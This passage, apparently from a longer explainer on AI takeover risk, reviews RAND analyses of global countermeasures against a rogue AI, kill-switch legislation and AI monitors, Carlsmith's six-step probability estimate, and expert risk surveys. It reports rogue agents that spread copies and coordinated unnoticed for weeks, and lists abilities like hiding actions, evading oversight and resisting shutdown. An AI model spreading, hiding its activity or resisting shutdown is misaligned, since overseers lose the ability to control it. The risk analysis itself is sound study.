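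*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure even from a superintelligence. The post calls this difficult, but adds that such defences would work equally well against a person or government using an obedient AI to seize power, so they are worth having even if premise 3, on misaligned goals, is false.

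*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three defences against an agent that has already spread around the world, all of which the United States could attempt on its own at short notice.

The most drastic way to stop an AI that is out of control is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth of its outside strength, and large computing facilities may be among the better protected buildings. The attack could therefore wreck the power grid but leave the AI's computers working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike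 and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the agent to spread and coordinate, but the shutdown would probably be incomplete because the network has so many alternative routes, and it would disrupt much of ordinary life. A specialised AI could target the rogue one more precisely, but nobody knows whether this would work, and people could lose control of the specialised AI too. Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable and that prevention matters most.

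He left out cutting the power to particular data centres because that is a local measure. Local measures look much better than global ones if people act early. A company or government can switch off one building without starting a war, and in the first weeks most of a rogue agent's copies might be in a few buildings. But after first seeing its agents' message board, OpenAI took about eight weeks to realise what they had done. At one doubling a week, a single copy would have become 256 in that time. Some of those might be in countries whose governments wouldn't cooperate.

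Detection and preparation may therefore matter more than the switch. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises about an attack by rogue AI agents. Participants prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

The Hugging Face attack prompted some preparation. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI monitoring the reasoning of others. An automatic system could act in seconds, where people took weeks, but only if it recognised the danger. Axios also notes that the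 most powerful systems run on many computers, so switching off a single machine would not stop them.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021) made a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans strategically and outdoes the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
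| Developers have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% |
| Versions that never seek power wrongly are much harder to make than versions that merely look good enough to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until almost everyone has lost power for good | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

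Multiplying them gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

or about 5%. The total is very sensitive to the two lowest figures. Someone who agreed with Carlsmith about everything else but doubled both 40% figures to 80% would get about 21%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

The fifth step is the closest to premises 5 and 7. It concerns the loss of power, not extinction, so RAND's finding that it's very hard to kill everyone is only a weak reason to lower the step's probability. A better reason is that it's hard to keep control permanently. But there is no reliable way to stop an agent that has already spread, which is a reason to raise the probability.

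Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives too low an estimate, a mistake Eliezer Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely give any step a probability near 100%, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion seems. Someone who gives a step 80% might split it into two and give each 85%, which lowers the combined probability to about 72% without any new evidence.

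People may also forget how much the earlier steps tell them about the later ones. Suppose AI is either hard to control, in which case two particular steps each have a 90% chance, or easy to control, in which case each has a 10% chance. If the two possibilities are equally likely, each step taken alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 25%. But the real chance that both happen is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.41$$

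because the first step, if it happens, is strong evidence that AI is hard to control. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to allow for this, and he added an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps. Whether he allowed for it enough is hard for anyone to check, including him. His total also leaves out catastrophes that happen in some other way, such as gradual disempowerment.

People can also make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to be true. Listing the steps separately protects against this, so it is worth doing even if the final figure is unreliable.

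### What experts' estimates can tell us

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by a large group of experts led by Bengio, said current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would first have to get much better at planning by itself over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

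The report came out before the summer's incidents, in which agents showed at least some of those abilities. Its conclusion holds because people could still shut the agents down, but there is now less reason to be confident that AI is far from having the listed abilities.

Estimates of the risk from future systems vary widely and cover different outcomes. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Carlsmith's revised estimate of the chance that humans permanently lose power is over 10% by 2070. Cohen puts the chance of a catastrophe from the kind of agent his argument describes at 39% or more.

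Even small differences in wording can affect survey answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked one group how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely.

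Such numbers are judgements, not measurements. They can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because there is no record of how often building superhuman planners has ended badly. Axios quotes a description of people who offer these numbers as "just giving you their gut feeling", though that may be unfair to someone who has spent months on the arguments.

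Events will also do little to show whose forecast was better, because a catastrophe may leave nobody to compare the forecasts and a safe outcome would be only weak evidence. Suppose one expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and another gives 20%. The first expert therefore gives a 95% chance of reaching 2070 safely and the second gives 80%, so a safe outcome would favour the first forecast by a factor of only about 1.2.
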